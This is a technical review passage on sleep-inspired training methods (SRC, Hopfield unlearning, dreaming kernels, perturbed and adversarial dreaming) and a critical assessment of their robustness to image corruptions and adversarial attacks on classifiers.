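Let $q$ be the share of the receiving unit's spikes that coincide with a spike from a given input. The average weight change per spike is $aq-b(1-q)$, which is positive only if $q$ is above $b/(a+b)$, or 45% with these settings. If the maximum firing rate and the step length combine in the usual way, even a pixel that was fully bright in every training picture would fire in only a third of the time steps. On CIFAR-10 the cut-off is only 23%, but no pixel fires in more than about 6.5% of the steps. In both cases,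 most first-layer weights should therefore fall, except those from pixels whose own spikes push the unit over its threshold.

### Early results on degraded digits

Krishnan and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST and tested it on noisy and blurred digits. Sleep raised its accuracy from about 20% to about 50%, but they had deliberately trained the network poorly to get a low starting point. They also acknowledge that the same network can handle degraded digits without sleep if trained on a much larger dataset.

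They looked for the mechanism in a toy task where a single layer of weights has to tell apart four black-and-white patterns of 10 by 10 pixels. Each pattern has 25 white pixels, and 15 of these overlap with other patterns. In Tadros's version of the task, ordinary training left the weights from a pattern's black pixels at about zero. Sleep made them negative and didn't change the weights from the white pixels. He argues that this wider spread between the weights makes the network more robust, because an input must change more before a wrong output overtakes the right one.

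The linear model from the previous section suggests that a wider spread alone doesn't improve robustness. An attack that can change each pixel by $\epsilon$ reduces the correct output's lead by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute differences between the two outputs' weights. Doubling every weight doubles both the lead and this reduction, so robustness stays the same. Sleep helps only if it increases the lead by a larger factor than it increases the reduction. It probably did in the toy task, since the smallest step at which FGSM, a one-step attack, succeeded rose from 0.0175 to 0.2025.

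In another experiment in the thesis, Tadros tried to separate the possible causes of the improvement. This network used spikes and a local learning rule from the start, and sleep changed both its weights and its firing thresholds. When he combined the weights from before sleep with the thresholds from after it, he found no significant difference from full sleep. With the new weights and the old thresholds, there was no significant improvement. But when he fixed the thresholds and weakened the inhibition between units, changing the weights alone worked as well as normal sleep. Sleep seems to help this network by quieting units that respond to nothing in particular, and it can do this through either the thresholds or the weights.

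### Tests against adversarial attacks

*Biologically inspired sleep algorithm for increased generalization and adversarial robustness* (Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues, 2020; reprinted in full in Tadros's thesis) tested the method against four attacks on the toy patterns, MNIST, and CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species with about 30 pictures of each. For CUB-200, the network's inputs were 2,048 numbers that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had extracted from each picture. The attacks changed these numbers, so the bird results are not direct evidence about perturbed photographs.

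The researchers compared sleep with defensive distillation and fine-tuning. *Defensive distillation* trains one network, softens its output probabilities, and trains a second network to reproduce them. Carlini and Wagner had already shown in 2016 that modified attacks get past it. *Fine-tuning* continues a network's training, here on correctly labelled examples from one attack. The researchers tested each fine-tuned network against the same attack it had trained on. The study did not include adversarial training with PGD, by then the standard method.

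The four attacks were FGSM, DeepFool, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) and the Boundary Attack. DeepFool repeatedly moves the image towards the nearest decision boundary, for up to 100 steps. JSMA changes a few influential pixels, for up to 500 steps. The Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label, starts from random noise that the network already misclassifies and moves towards the original image for up to 1,000 steps, keeping the label wrong.

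For FGSM, the table gives the median of the smallest step that changed the label. For the other attacks, it gives the median of the mean squared change per input value. Higher numbers mean a more robust network.

| Data and attack | No defence | Distillation | Fine-tuning | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| MNIST, DeepFool | 0.0042 | 0.0043 | 0.0074 | 0.0484 |
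| MNIST, JSMA | 0.0477 | 0.0347 | 0.0530 | 0.0059 |
| MNIST, Boundary Attack | 0.0525 | 0.0525 | 0.0544 | 0.0488 |
| Birds, FGSM | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.065 | 0.060 |
| Birds, DeepFool | 0.0027 | 0.0019 | 0.0044 | 0.0025 |
| Birds, Boundary Attack | 0.9751 | 0.9034 | 0.9976 | 0.9957 |

Sleep appears to help a lot against FGSM and DeepFool on MNIST but makes little difference on the bird images, where fine-tuning did slightly better. The JSMA result is mixed, because the attack succeeded on 73% of digits after sleep, down from 96%, but the successful attacks needed much smaller changes. The published JSMA figures for the undefended network are identical for digits and birds, even to the second decimal of the success rate, so one set may be a copying error.

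Sleep also greatly reduced clean accuracy on MNIST, to 80%, and the network had "essentially forgotten" the last two digits. The analysis leaves out every image that a network misclassified before the attack, so the sleep network's medians mostly cover digits that it still recognised. The researchers' explanation is that sleep enlarges the region of input space belonging to some classes at the expense of others. If so, a 7 could become harder to attack partly because the network no longer recognised 9s, which would raise the medians without making the network more useful.

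They also tuned the settings of the sleep phase to maximise robustness to FGSM on the training images, and reused those settings for the other three attacks. They chose different settings for noise and blur, so the study has no single network that sleep made robust to both attacks and corruptions.

None of the attacks was adaptive. The researchers considered gradient masking and cited the Boundary Attack as evidence against it. This attack uses no gradients, and the sleep network resisted it better on the birds and the toy patterns. But the attack was too weak to rule out gradient masking. On the undefended bird network, its mean squared change was about 360 times DeepFool's, so it had probably made little progress from its random starting point.

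The MNIST results give some reason to suspect masking. The Boundary Attack sometimes ended on a visibly noisy picture, so the researchers applied a distance threshold. With the threshold, its score was 0.0094 for the sleep network and 0.0073 for the undefended one. Taking square roots, the typical change per pixel was 13% larger for the sleep network, while DeepFool's figures imply it was 240% larger. DeepFool also did no better against the sleep network than a single FGSM step, since a step of 0.22 has a mean squared size of 0.0484. On the undefended network, DeepFool needed only about half of FGSM's mean squared change. Athalye and colleagues listed a warning sign close to this loss of an iterative attack's advantage over a one-step attack. This isn't proof, because the medians may cover different images.

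The results on corrupted images are easier to interpret. A network fine-tuned on blurred digits scored above 80% on blurred digits but barely improved on noisy ones, while sleep improved accuracy on both. Sleep also made the network's internal responses to examples of the same digit more alike and its responses to different digits less alike. Distillation and fine-tuning did the same, so this effect doesn't explain what is special about sleep.

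### Sleep compared with fine-tuning on corruptions

Delanois and colleagues provide the most useful measurements of SRC. Their networks had two convolutional layers, which detect local features, and two fully connected layers, which turn the features into a label. They trained on clean images only, applied SRC to the convolutional layers, and repeated everything ten times with different random seeds. They tested the networks on blur, Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper (impulse) noise and, for CIFAR-10, speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random number.

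On MNIST, average accuracy over the clean and corrupted test sets rose from 56% to 64%. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, with each corruption averaged over three strengths.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | Blur | Salt and pepper | Gaussian noise | Speckle | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sleep | 72% | 27% | 20% | 16% | 30% | 27% |
| SRC | 57% | 17% | 30% | 25% | 45% | 31% |
| SRC, final layers refitted | 69% | 26% | 27% | 21% | 42% | 32% |
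| Fine-tuned on blur | 70% | 59% | 26% | 21% | 40% | 39% |
| Fine-tuned on Gaussian noise | 69% | 31% | 51% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Fine-tuned on all four | 69% | 56% | 54% | 48% | 61% | 56% |

SRC raised accuracy on all three kinds of pixel noise by between 9 and 15 points, but lowered it by 15 points on clean images and also reduced it on blurred ones. Delanois and colleagues suspected that the final layers no longer matched the altered filters, so they froze the convolutional layers and retrained the final ones on clean, labelled images for five passes through the data. This brought clean accuracy back to 69% and kept most of the gain on noise. The retrained network is more useful in practice, but the full method is no longer unsupervised because the retraining uses labels.

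Fine-tuning did far better. The network trained on all the corruptions reached 56% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on MNIST. Even a CIFAR-10 network trained on a single type of corruption did better on average than SRC. SRC did beat fine-tuning on noise when the fine-tuned networks had trained only on blur. On MNIST, the blur-trained network averaged 53% under Gaussian noise, compared with 58% for the network without sleep and 71% for SRC. Training on noise transferred much more widely, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that the simple data or small networks may be responsible.

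They counter that fine-tuning takes a lot of computation and requires knowing the corruption in advance. Each specialised network trained for ten more passes through a dataset seven times the size of the original, the equivalent of 70 passes through the original dataset, compared with 50 for the initial training. SRC needed no additional data and took 222 time steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, where each step is one pass of a random pattern through the network.

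This is a fair point about the sleep phase itself, but the comparison leaves out the search for its settings. Delanois and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm, which tries many combinations and recombines the best ones, to maximise accuracy on validation images with blur and salt-and-pepper noise. That search takes compute and labelled images with known corruptions. They say SRC requires no prior knowledge of the perturbation, which is true of the weight updates but not of the whole procedure. Accuracy did improve on Gaussian and speckle noise, which were not part of the search. However, salt-and-pepper noise is similar enough to Gaussian noise that the two were interchangeable in Preble and colleagues' experiment. Accuracy on blurred images fell even though the search included blur.

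The comparison may also have used more fine-tuning than necessary. Corrupted copies of training images take little compute to make, and one pass through them might have achieved most of the gain. A network trained from the start with a general-purpose augmentation such as AugMix or TrivialAugment would be a better baseline too, because those methods don't require knowledge of the test corruption either.

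### What changes in the filters

Delanois and colleagues noticed that the weights within a filter varied more from one position to the next after sleep. They call these differences the filter's spatial gradient. In the first MNIST layer, their measure of spread rose from 0.072 to 0.147. Larger differences could make a filter respond more strongly to edges and less to random specks, so they tested whether the larger spread was enough to explain the gain.

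This control, *gradient expansion*, moved every weight in the network without sleep away from zero by a fixed amount for each layer, chosen so that the distribution of spatial gradients resembled the one after SRC. Average accuracy was 55% on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10, no better than before. Refitting the final layers afterwards didn't help either, so SRC's gain is unlikely to come from the extra training of those layers. Increasing the contrast of all the filters doesn't produce the benefit, so the gain must depend on which weights SRC changes.

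The researchers interpret this as a selective expansion of useful gradients. The evidence for that is weaker, especially on CIFAR-10, where the distribution of gradients barely changed but clean accuracy fell by 15 points. A distribution of differences also doesn't show where in the filter they occur. The researchers also mapped which parts of each digit most influenced the output and scored how well the map overlapped with the pen strokes. The score rose from 0.145 to 0.229 after SRC, but only to 0.146 after gradient expansion. On CIFAR-10, some images showed a clear improvement and others showed none.

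A further control that applied the same local Hebbian rule while real training images drove the network would show whether random input matters. Another that made random weight changes of the same size would show whether the Hebbian rule matters.

### Flat in the weights, steep in the inputs

A more recent explanation is about the loss. Chawda, Delanois and colleagues, in *Sleep-Like Replay Reduces Loss-Landscape Sharpness to Improve Generalization* (2026), a two-page student abstract, measured how much the loss $L$ changes when someone nudges the weights $\theta$:

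$$S(\theta;\epsilon)=\max_{\|\Delta\|_2\le\epsilon}L(\theta+\Delta)-\min_{\|\Delta\|_2\le\epsilon}L(\theta+\Delta)$$

The researchers estimated the network's *sharpness* by moving its weights a fixed distance up and down the gradient of the loss. On a small MNIST network, SRC raised accuracy on noisy digits by about 10% on average and cut sharpness about threefold. They conclude that sleep makes the network less sensitive to corruptions by moving it to a flatter region of the loss.

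But $\Delta$ is a change to the weights, while a corruption changes the input, and a network's sensitivity to one doesn't determine its sensitivity to the other. For example, the network $f(x)=w_2\max(0,w_1x)$ has one input and two weights. At $x=1$, it outputs 1 both when $w_1=w_2=1$ and when $w_1=10$ and $w_2=0.1$, and these two versions agree on every other input too. Changing $x$ by 0.01 changes either output by 0.01. A step of length 0.01 in the weights, taken in the steepest direction, changes the first output by about 0.014 and the second by about 0.10, so the second network is about seven times as sharp even though the two are equally robust to changes in the input.

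Sharpness measured at a fixed distance therefore depends on how large the weights are and how they are spread over the layers, and SRC changes both. It also depends on the network's confidence. For example, multiplying every weight in a network without bias terms by 0.9 would not change the predicted label of any image, clean or corrupted. But it would shrink the scores, which would lower the loss on badly misclassified images and usually make that loss less sensitive to the weights. A similar effect could account for part of the threefold drop.

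Flatness in the weights and flatness in the input are connected, at least in the first layer. An input change $\delta$ alters that layer's activity by $W\delta$, where $W$ is its weight matrix. A weight change $\Delta$ has the same effect on an image $x$ whenever $\Delta x=W\delta$, and the smallest such change has size $\|W\delta\|_2/\|x\|_2$. If small weight changes never damaged any individual image, then sufficiently small input changes couldn't either. Sharpness doesn't measure this, because it is based on the average loss when the same weight change is applied to all the images, whereas an attack uses a separate $\delta$ for each image. The MNIST result is consistent with flatness helping against noise, but testing this requires changing sharpness without changing anything else.

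### Calibration on ImageNet

Delanois, Ahuja and colleagues (2026), in *Slumbering to Precision*, applied SRC to much larger networks, this time to improve calibration. A network is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Large networks are often overconfident. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins.

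The researchers applied SRC only to the final fully connected layers. On CIFAR-100, it cut the calibration error of a ResNet-152 by 79%, while accuracy went from 84.9% to 84.8%. *Temperature scaling*, a standard remedy that divides all the output scores by one number, cut the error by 73%. On ImageNet, the results varied with the design of the network. SRC hardly changed ResNets with a single final layer. In a ResNet-152 with two hidden layers added to the end, it reduced calibration error from 0.079 to 0.020 and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. GoogLeNet's calibration error also fell, but its accuracy dropped from 69.7% to 60.1%. With additional hidden layers, its accuracy dropped by only 0.1 points.

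Most weights in the CIFAR-100 network decreased, as the 45% cut-off in the MNIST example would suggest for this kind of rule. Fewer of its units were active after sleep, too. For most images, the share of hidden-layer values above zero fell from between 82% and 90% to between 67% and 81%.

The study doesn't test corrupted images or attacks, so these results don't measure robustness. Better calibration doesn't imply better robustness. Temperature scaling, for example, can greatly improve calibration without correcting a single wrong label, because dividing every score by the same number never changes which score is highest. SRC does change the weights, so it might affect accuracy on corrupted images. Testing these same networks on ImageNet-C would show whether it does.

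### Tests from outside the laboratory

All of these SRC studies come from Maxim Bazhenov's laboratory at the University of California San Diego and its collaborators. A separate group, Talafha, Rekabdar and colleagues (2020), adapted the idea in *Biologically Inspired Sleep Algorithm for Variational Auto-Encoders*. They applied a sleep phase to variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and reconstruct the image from it. They report better reconstructions and better classification on noisy inputs than a standard autoencoder. But real training images drive their sleep phase, and they use a different learning rule that approximately reduces the reconstruction error. Their result is therefore encouraging for spiking sleep phases in general, but it doesn't replicate noise-driven SRC.

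The claim of adversarial robustness most needs independent testing. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) reduced the accuracy of a defence published at a leading security conference to 0% by changing one line of its evaluation code. SRC would be unusually easy to test because, once the ReLU units are back, the network is an ordinary classifier with no randomness or spikes, so AutoAttack can run on it without modification. The test should also report clean accuracy for each digit and count every digit the network has forgotten as an error.

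## Unlearning false memories in associative networks

SRC strengthens connections between units that fire together while random spikes drive the network. A much older method also runs a network from random activity, but it weakens the connections between units that end up in the same state. It was developed for associative memories, which are networks that store patterns and recover a whole pattern from a damaged copy. Robustness here means the largest share of a pattern's bits that can flip at random while the network still recovers the pattern.

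### How a Hopfield network recalls a pattern

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, introduced the standard model. It has $N$ units, each in state $+1$ or $-1$, and every pair of units has a connection with the same weight in both directions. To store $P$ patterns $\xi^1,\dots,\xi^P$, Hebb's rule sets the weights to

$$J_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\xi_i^\mu\,\xi_j^\mu,\qquad J_{ii}=0$$

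The weight between two units is positive if they agree in most of the patterns and negative if they usually disagree. To recall a pattern, the program sets the units to a damaged copy $S$ and updates them one at a time in random order until none changes. Each update sets unit $i$ to the sign of its total input, $h_i=\sum_j J_{ij}S_j$.

The process always stops, because no update can raise the energy

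$$E(S)=-\frac12\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}S_iS_j\approx-\frac N2\sum_{\mu}m_\mu^2,\qquad m_\mu=\frac1N\sum_i\xi_i^\mu S_i$$

The approximation omits a constant that is the same for every state. The *overlap* $m_\mu$ is the share of units that agree with pattern $\mu$ minus the share that disagree. A stored pattern has an overlap of 1 with itself and, if the patterns are random, close to 0 with the others. Its energy is about $-N/2$, and it sits at the bottom of an energy valley. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of states from which the network settles into that pattern.

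Flipping a share $f$ of the bits lowers the overlap to $1-2f$. Each unit then receives an input of $1-2f$ towards its correct value, plus interference from the other patterns with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{P/N}$. For example, with 1,000 units, 50 patterns and 20% of the bits flipped, the correct input is 0.6 and the interference is about 0.22, so fewer than 1 unit in 200 would be wrong after a single update of the whole network. Interference grows with the number of patterns, and recall fails altogether once the *load* $P/N$ passes about 0.138, or 138 patterns for 1,000 units.

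### False memories

Storing patterns also creates stable states that nobody stored. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983) gave an example with 16 units in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, and compared each half of a pattern to one part of a memory, such as a name or a colour.

| State | First half | Second half | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory 1 | ++++−−−− | ++−+−+−− | Walter, white |
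| Memory 2 | ++++−−−− | −−+−+−++ | Walter, black |
| Memory 3 | ++−−++−− | +−−++−−+ | Harold, grey |
| False memory | ++++−−−− | +−−++−−+ | Walter, grey |

At every unit, the false memory has the value that at least two of the three memories share. It agrees with each memory at 12 of the 16 units, so its overlap with each is $(12-4)/16=1/2$. By the formula, its energy is $-\tfrac N2\cdot 3\cdot\tfrac14=-\tfrac{3N}{8}$, which is higher than the $-N/2$ of a real memory but still a local minimum. A network that starts near this state will settle into it and output a grey Walter.

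### Unlearning and its limits

In 1983, Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison proposed that dream sleep weakens unwanted associations by a kind of reverse learning. (A later section covers theories of why animals dream.) Hopfield and colleagues had independently tried a similar process in their network, without sleep in mind. It repeats these steps:

1. Set every unit to $+1$ or $-1$ at random.
2. Let the network settle into a stable state $S$.
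3. Subtract a small multiple of that state from the weights: $\Delta J_{ij}=-\frac{\epsilon}{N}S_iS_j$.

The process needs no labels and no access to the stored patterns. Substituting the weight change into the energy formula shows that a state with overlap $q$ with $S$ rises by

$$\Delta E=\frac{\epsilon N}{2}\,q^2$$

If the network has settled into the false memory, that state has $q=1$ and its energy rises by $\epsilon N/2$. Each real memory has $q=1/2$, so its energy rises by $\epsilon N/8$. With 16 units and $\epsilon=0.01$, these increases are 0.08 and 0.02. Repeated steps therefore raise the false memory's energy four times as fast as that of each real memory.

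Hopfield and colleagues tested unlearning on a network of 32 units with five memories. Before unlearning, some memories attracted three times as many random starting states as others. Unlearning reduced this ratio to 1.4, and false memories attracted fewer starts than before. This is good evidence that the basins of the real memories grew. But a random start differs from any given memory in about half its bits, so the result doesn't show how many flipped bits the network can correct when the cue clearly resembles one memory.

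The rule also weakens real memories whenever the network settles into one. The three patterns in the table combine into four mixtures, because each pattern can enter with its signs reversed. Suppose the network unlearns all four equally often, until the steps for each add up to $a$. In a large network, the weakest input that holds a mixture in place falls from $1/2$ to $1/2-a$, while the input that holds a real memory in place falls from $1$ to $1-a$. The mixtures become unstable once $a$ passes $1/2$, which takes 50 steps per mixture at $\epsilon=0.01$. By then the input that holds each real memory in place has fallen by half. After that, every random start ends in a real memory or its mirror image, so each further step weakens a real memory.

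The right amount of unlearning therefore depends on the network. *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning* (2026) treats the strength of unlearning and the amount of randomness in the units as settings to optimise together. In simulations with 200 units, *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength* (2026) found that below the critical load, unlearning made no difference at first and eventually erased everything. Limiting the size of the weights prevented the sudden loss of all memories at high loads, and unlearning then roughly tripled the number of memories the network could store. This fits the earlier finding by Hopfield and colleagues that limiting the weights was no substitute for unlearning.

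### The dreaming kernel

Later researchers replaced the repeated simulation with a formula. It starts from a variant by Plakhov and Semenov that doesn't let the network settle. The program sets the units at random, computes their inputs and subtracts $\epsilon h_ih_j$ from each weight. Averaged over random states, $h_ih_j$ equals $(J^2)_{ij}$, so for very small steps the weights follow

$$\frac{dJ}{dt}=-J^2\quad\Rightarrow\quad J(t)=J(0)\,\big(\mathbb I+tJ(0)\big)^{-1}$$

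where $t$ is the total amount of unlearning and $\mathbb I$ is the identity matrix. Fachechi, Agliari and Barra (2018), in *Dreaming neural networks*, multiplied this by $1+t$ so that the weights would not shrink towards zero. In terms of the stored patterns, their weights are

$$J_{ij}(t)=\frac1N\sum_{\mu,\nu}\xi_i^\mu\Big[(1+t)(\mathbb I+tC)^{-1}\Big]_{\mu\nu}\xi_j^\nu$$

where $C_{\mu\nu}$ is the overlap between patterns $\mu$ and $\nu$. The part in square brackets is the *dreaming kernel*. At $t=0$ it gives Hebb's rule.

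Suppose two stored patterns have an overlap of $1/2$. Hebb's rule gives a strength of 1.5 to their sum, $\xi^1+\xi^2$, which represents what they have in common, and 0.5 to their difference, $\xi^1-\xi^2$. The network therefore responds three times as strongly to what the patterns share as to how they differ. The kernel changes a strength $\lambda$ into $\lambda(1+t)/(1+t\lambda)$. At $t=5$ the two strengths are 1.06 and 0.86, and both approach 1 as $t$ grows.

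Removing this imbalance greatly increases capacity. Fachechi and colleagues calculated a critical load of about 0.4 at $t=1$ and 0.8 at $t=5$, compared with 0.138 without dreaming. For very large $t$ they obtained 1.07, slightly above the proven maximum of 1 for symmetric weights, and they attribute the excess to an approximation. At the maximum load, a network of 1,000 units could hold about 1,000 patterns instead of 138.

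They describe the factor $1+t$ as reinforcement of the real memories and the rest of the kernel as removal of the false ones. The reinforcement helps when the units behave randomly. Without it, a lightly loaded network tolerates only $1/(1+t)$ as much randomness. But if each unit simply takes the sign of its input, multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing, so the whole benefit for damaged cues comes from removing the false memories.

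The formula uses the overlaps between all the stored patterns, so a program that applies it doesn't generate any states. Experiments with the kernel show what ideal unlearning would achieve, which may be better than what a network achieves with a limited number of its own random states.

### Dreaming with several linked memories

In *Do Hopfield Networks Dream of Stored Patterns?*, Barra, Durante and colleagues (2026) applied the kernel to three networks connected to one another, which stand for different senses such as sight and hearing. Each memory consists of one pattern per network. The networks receive only noisy copies of the true patterns, so the kernel has to reduce both the interference between memories and the errors in the training data.

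Barra and colleagues measured robustness by flipping bits in the cue and finding the share of flipped bits at which recall succeeded half the time. This share rose with the amount of dreaming. They call the increase marked but don't give its size, so the result supports wider basins of attraction but doesn't show how much wider they are.

In another test, all three networks started from the same blend of noisy examples, and each had to recover its own part of the memory. The networks had 400 units each and stored 72 memories, a load of 0.18, and the cues had 10% additional noise. Without dreaming, this worked only when the blend contained similar amounts of each part, but with dreaming at $t=64$ it worked for nearly every blend, including those based on a single part. In other tests, a moderate amount of dreaming nearly doubled the load the networks could handle and reduced the number of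 noisy training examples they needed by 40–60%.

The network also needed fewer examples when the patterns were derived from MNIST digits, although that test reportedly used 20 digit classes and MNIST has ten. The rest of the evidence comes mainly from random patterns, which are much easier to keep apart than photographs of similar objects.

The *pseudo-inverse* rule, a standard formula that removes the interference between patterns in one calculation, could serve as a simpler baseline. In a single network, the kernel becomes this rule for large $t$. Barra and colleagues accept this but argue that linked networks are different, because cleaning up one helps the others during recall. However, each network's kernel depends only on that network's own examples, so using pseudo-inverse weights in all three should give almost the same result as a long period of dreaming. The reported experiments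 compare dreaming only with no dreaming.

### Settled states as training noise

In *Training neural networks with structured noise improves classification and generalization*, Benedetti and Ventura (2023) determined whether the states a Hopfield network generates itself are better training material than randomly damaged copies of the original memories. They compared unlearning with an algorithm that Gardner and colleagues published in 1989.

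Gardner's algorithm flips random bits in a stored pattern $\xi$ to get a noisy copy $S$, then updates the units once to get an output $S'$. Wherever the output differs from $\xi$, the algorithm changes the weights to move the output towards $\xi$. With very little noise, this produces a support vector machine, a network with the largest possible safety margin around each memory. More noise makes the result worse over most of the range. At the maximum, where nearly half the bits are flipped and the copy is almost unrelated to the original, the algorithm only reproduces Hebb's rule. Bishop's result doesn't predict this, because his small-noise approximation no longer holds.

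Benedetti and Ventura then kept the noise at its maximum but chose the noisy states more carefully. They wrote the update, in a symmetric form with learning rate $\lambda$, as

$$\delta J_{ij}=\frac{\lambda}{2N}\big(\xi_iS_j+S_i\xi_j\big)-\frac{\lambda}{2N}\big(S'_iS_j+S_iS'_j\big)$$

The first term contains the correct pattern $\xi$, but it averages out over many small steps because $S$ is almost unrelated to $\xi$. If the network has settled in state $S$, another update changes nothing, so $S'=S$ and the second term becomes $-\frac{\lambda}{N}S_iS_j$. Supervised training on noisy copies then reduces to the unlearning rule from 1983, which does not use the original patterns. In a test with 500 units and 250 patterns, the two methods produced closely matching weights.

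The same equations show what makes a state useful. Unlearning $S$ changes the input that supports bit $i$ of memory $\mu$ by

$$\Delta\big(\xi_i^\mu h_i^\mu\big)=-\lambda\,m_\mu\,\xi_i^\mu S_i$$

where $h_i^\mu$ is the input to unit $i$ when the network is in memory $\mu$. If $S$ resembles the memory overall ($m_\mu>0$) but has bit $i$ wrong, that bit gains support. If $S$ has the bit right, it loses some. The best training states are therefore near misses that get the memory's most weakly supported bits wrong.

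Benedetti and Ventura found that settled states tend to have this property when the weights come from Hebb's rule. States sampled at high energy, which are close to random, have much less of it. Settled states were also poor training material in a network with random weights and no memories. So the useful structure comes from interference between stored memories, and states acquire it as the network settles. This structure was strongest at the start of unlearning and weakened as the false memories disappeared.

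This is the clearest case so far in which self-generated inputs work better than random noise of the same strength. In a Hopfield network of $N$ neurons, unlearning works up to about $0.6N$ patterns and gives basins of attraction about as wide as those of a support vector machine. But a supervised algorithm that trains directly on the original patterns can store more, up to $2N$, or $N$ with symmetric weights.

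Preble and colleagues retrained with labels, using noise whose correlations came from modified pictures. They argue that such noise helps by padding the margin. It should be large in directions that the classifier ought to ignore and small in directions that separate the classes. Unlearning has a similar effect but does not require specifying these directions, because the network's own errors reveal them.

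### From stored patterns to classifiers

A deep classifier usually has no states to settle into, because activity passes through its layers only once. Unlearning in a classifier would need another way to find false memories, perhaps a search for meaningless inputs that the classifier labels with confidence. SRC doesn't do this, and it strengthens connections that unlearning would weaken. The success of one rule is therefore not evidence that the other works, even though both run offline and start from noise.

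The tasks differ as well. Benedetti and Ventura use "generalisation" to mean recovering a stored pattern from a damaged copy, whereas a classifier has to label a new car that isn't a training photograph with some bits flipped. The idea that training noise should target the network's current weaknesses might carry over, but adversarial training already does this with labelled examples and an explicit attack.

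The experiments also used random starts and random flips, which say little about an attacker who chooses the bits. In a large network with only three unrelated memories, recall succeeds even after random flips of almost half the bits. But suppose an attacker flips a share $g$ of the bits of one memory, all at units where the other two memories agree with each other and disagree with it. The overlap with the correct memory falls to $1-2g$, and the overlaps with the other two rise to $2g$. At those units, the input towards the correct value is

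$$(1-2g)-2g-2g=1-6g$$

This becomes negative when $g$ passes $1/6$, and the network then settles into the false memory. If unlearning has just made all four mixtures unstable ($a=1/2$), the input is $\tfrac12(1-4g)$ instead, and the attacker must flip a quarter of the bits. In this small example, unlearning doesn't affect robustness to random flips, but an attacker who chooses which bits to flip needs 50% more flips. Testing whether unlearning still protects against chosen flips at high loads, where false memories also interfere with ordinary recall, would require an attack designed for the network.

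## Training on distorted reconstructions from a learned generator

Deperrois, Petrovici and colleagues (2021), in *Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming*, built a network that generates images resembling photographs. SRC and Hopfield's unlearning don't produce such images, and random activity drives their sleep phases. In a step called perturbed replay, the network learns to recover the codes of recent photographs from partly covered reconstructions. The researchers also trained the network without this step and compared how well the two versions handled partly covered photographs.

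The wake-sleep algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published in 1995, is a precursor of this model. It trains a generator together with an encoder, which turns images into codes. In the wake phase, the encoder processes real images and the generator learns to reproduce them from their codes. In the sleep phase, the generator makes an image, called a fantasy, from a random code, and the encoder learns to recover that code. The sleep phase needs no labels because the code itself is the training target. The generator learns only in the wake phase, so the sleep phase doesn't make the fantasies more realistic. Deperrois and colleagues also trained the encoder to recover a known code, but they took the code from memory and damaged the generated image. They added another sleep phase in which the generator learns.

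### The encoder, the generator and the memory

The encoder $E$ has four convolutional layers and reduces a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels to a code $z$ of 256 numbers. The generator $G$ has the same layers in reverse order. The encoder also acts as a *discriminator*, with a second output $d$ that branches off after the third layer and estimates the probability that a picture is real rather than generated. The memory is a list of codes and stands in for the hippocampus, a brain region that stores recent experiences.

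Training runs in cycles of three phases, named after waking, non-rapid-eye-movement (NREM) sleep and rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep. Each cycle uses a batch of 64 photographs. The formulas below give the loss for one photograph, and the program averages this loss over the batch.

In the wake phase, the encoder turns each photograph $x$ into a code $z=E(x)$, which goes into memory, and the generator tries to rebuild the photograph from it. The loss is

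$$L_{\text{wake}}=\|x-G(E(x))\|^2-\log d(x)+L_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and both the encoder and the generator learn from it. The other terms train only the encoder. The term $-\log d(x)$ is small when the network recognises the photograph as real. The last term keeps the codes on a fixed scale. If $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $j$-th number in the code over the batch, it is

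$$L_{\text{KL}}=\frac{1}{2\cdot256}\sum_{j=1}^{256}\big(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2\big)$$

This penalty is zero when every number has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If all the standard deviations shrank to 0.1, it would rise to about 1.8. Without a penalty like this, an encoder could make its codes easy to recover by giving every picture nearly the same code.

In the NREM phase, no photographs come in. The generator turns each stored code back into a picture, and the program covers part of it with a mask $\omega$. To make the mask, it picks a square size between 1 and 8 pixels and a probability between 0 and 1, divides the picture into squares of that size, and turns each square grey with that probability. With squares of 4 pixels, for example, a picture has 64 squares, and a probability of 30% covers about 19 of them. The encoder then learns to recover the stored code from what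 is left:

$$L_{\text{NREM}}=\|z-E(G(z)\odot\omega)\|^2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each pixel by its value in the mask, 0 or 1. Deperrois and colleagues call this *perturbed dreaming*. The generator doesn't change in this phase.

In the REM phase, the generator starts from a code that no photograph produced. It mixes the code of one photograph, a code $z_{\text{old}}$ from the previous batch and random noise $\varepsilon$:

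$$z_{\text{mix}}=\tfrac14z+\tfrac14z_{\text{old}}+\tfrac12\varepsilon,\qquad L_{\text{REM}}=-\log\big(1-d(G(z_{\text{mix}}))\big)$$

Training adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce this loss, so that it recognises the picture as generated, and the generator's weights to increase it, so that its pictures pass for real. For example, the loss is about 0.11 when $d$ is 0.1, and rises to about 0.92 if a better picture raises $d$ to 0.6. This is called *adversarial dreaming*. "Adversarial" refers to the contest between generator and discriminator, as in generative adversarial networks (GANs), not to adversarial perturbations.

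### Accuracy on clean images

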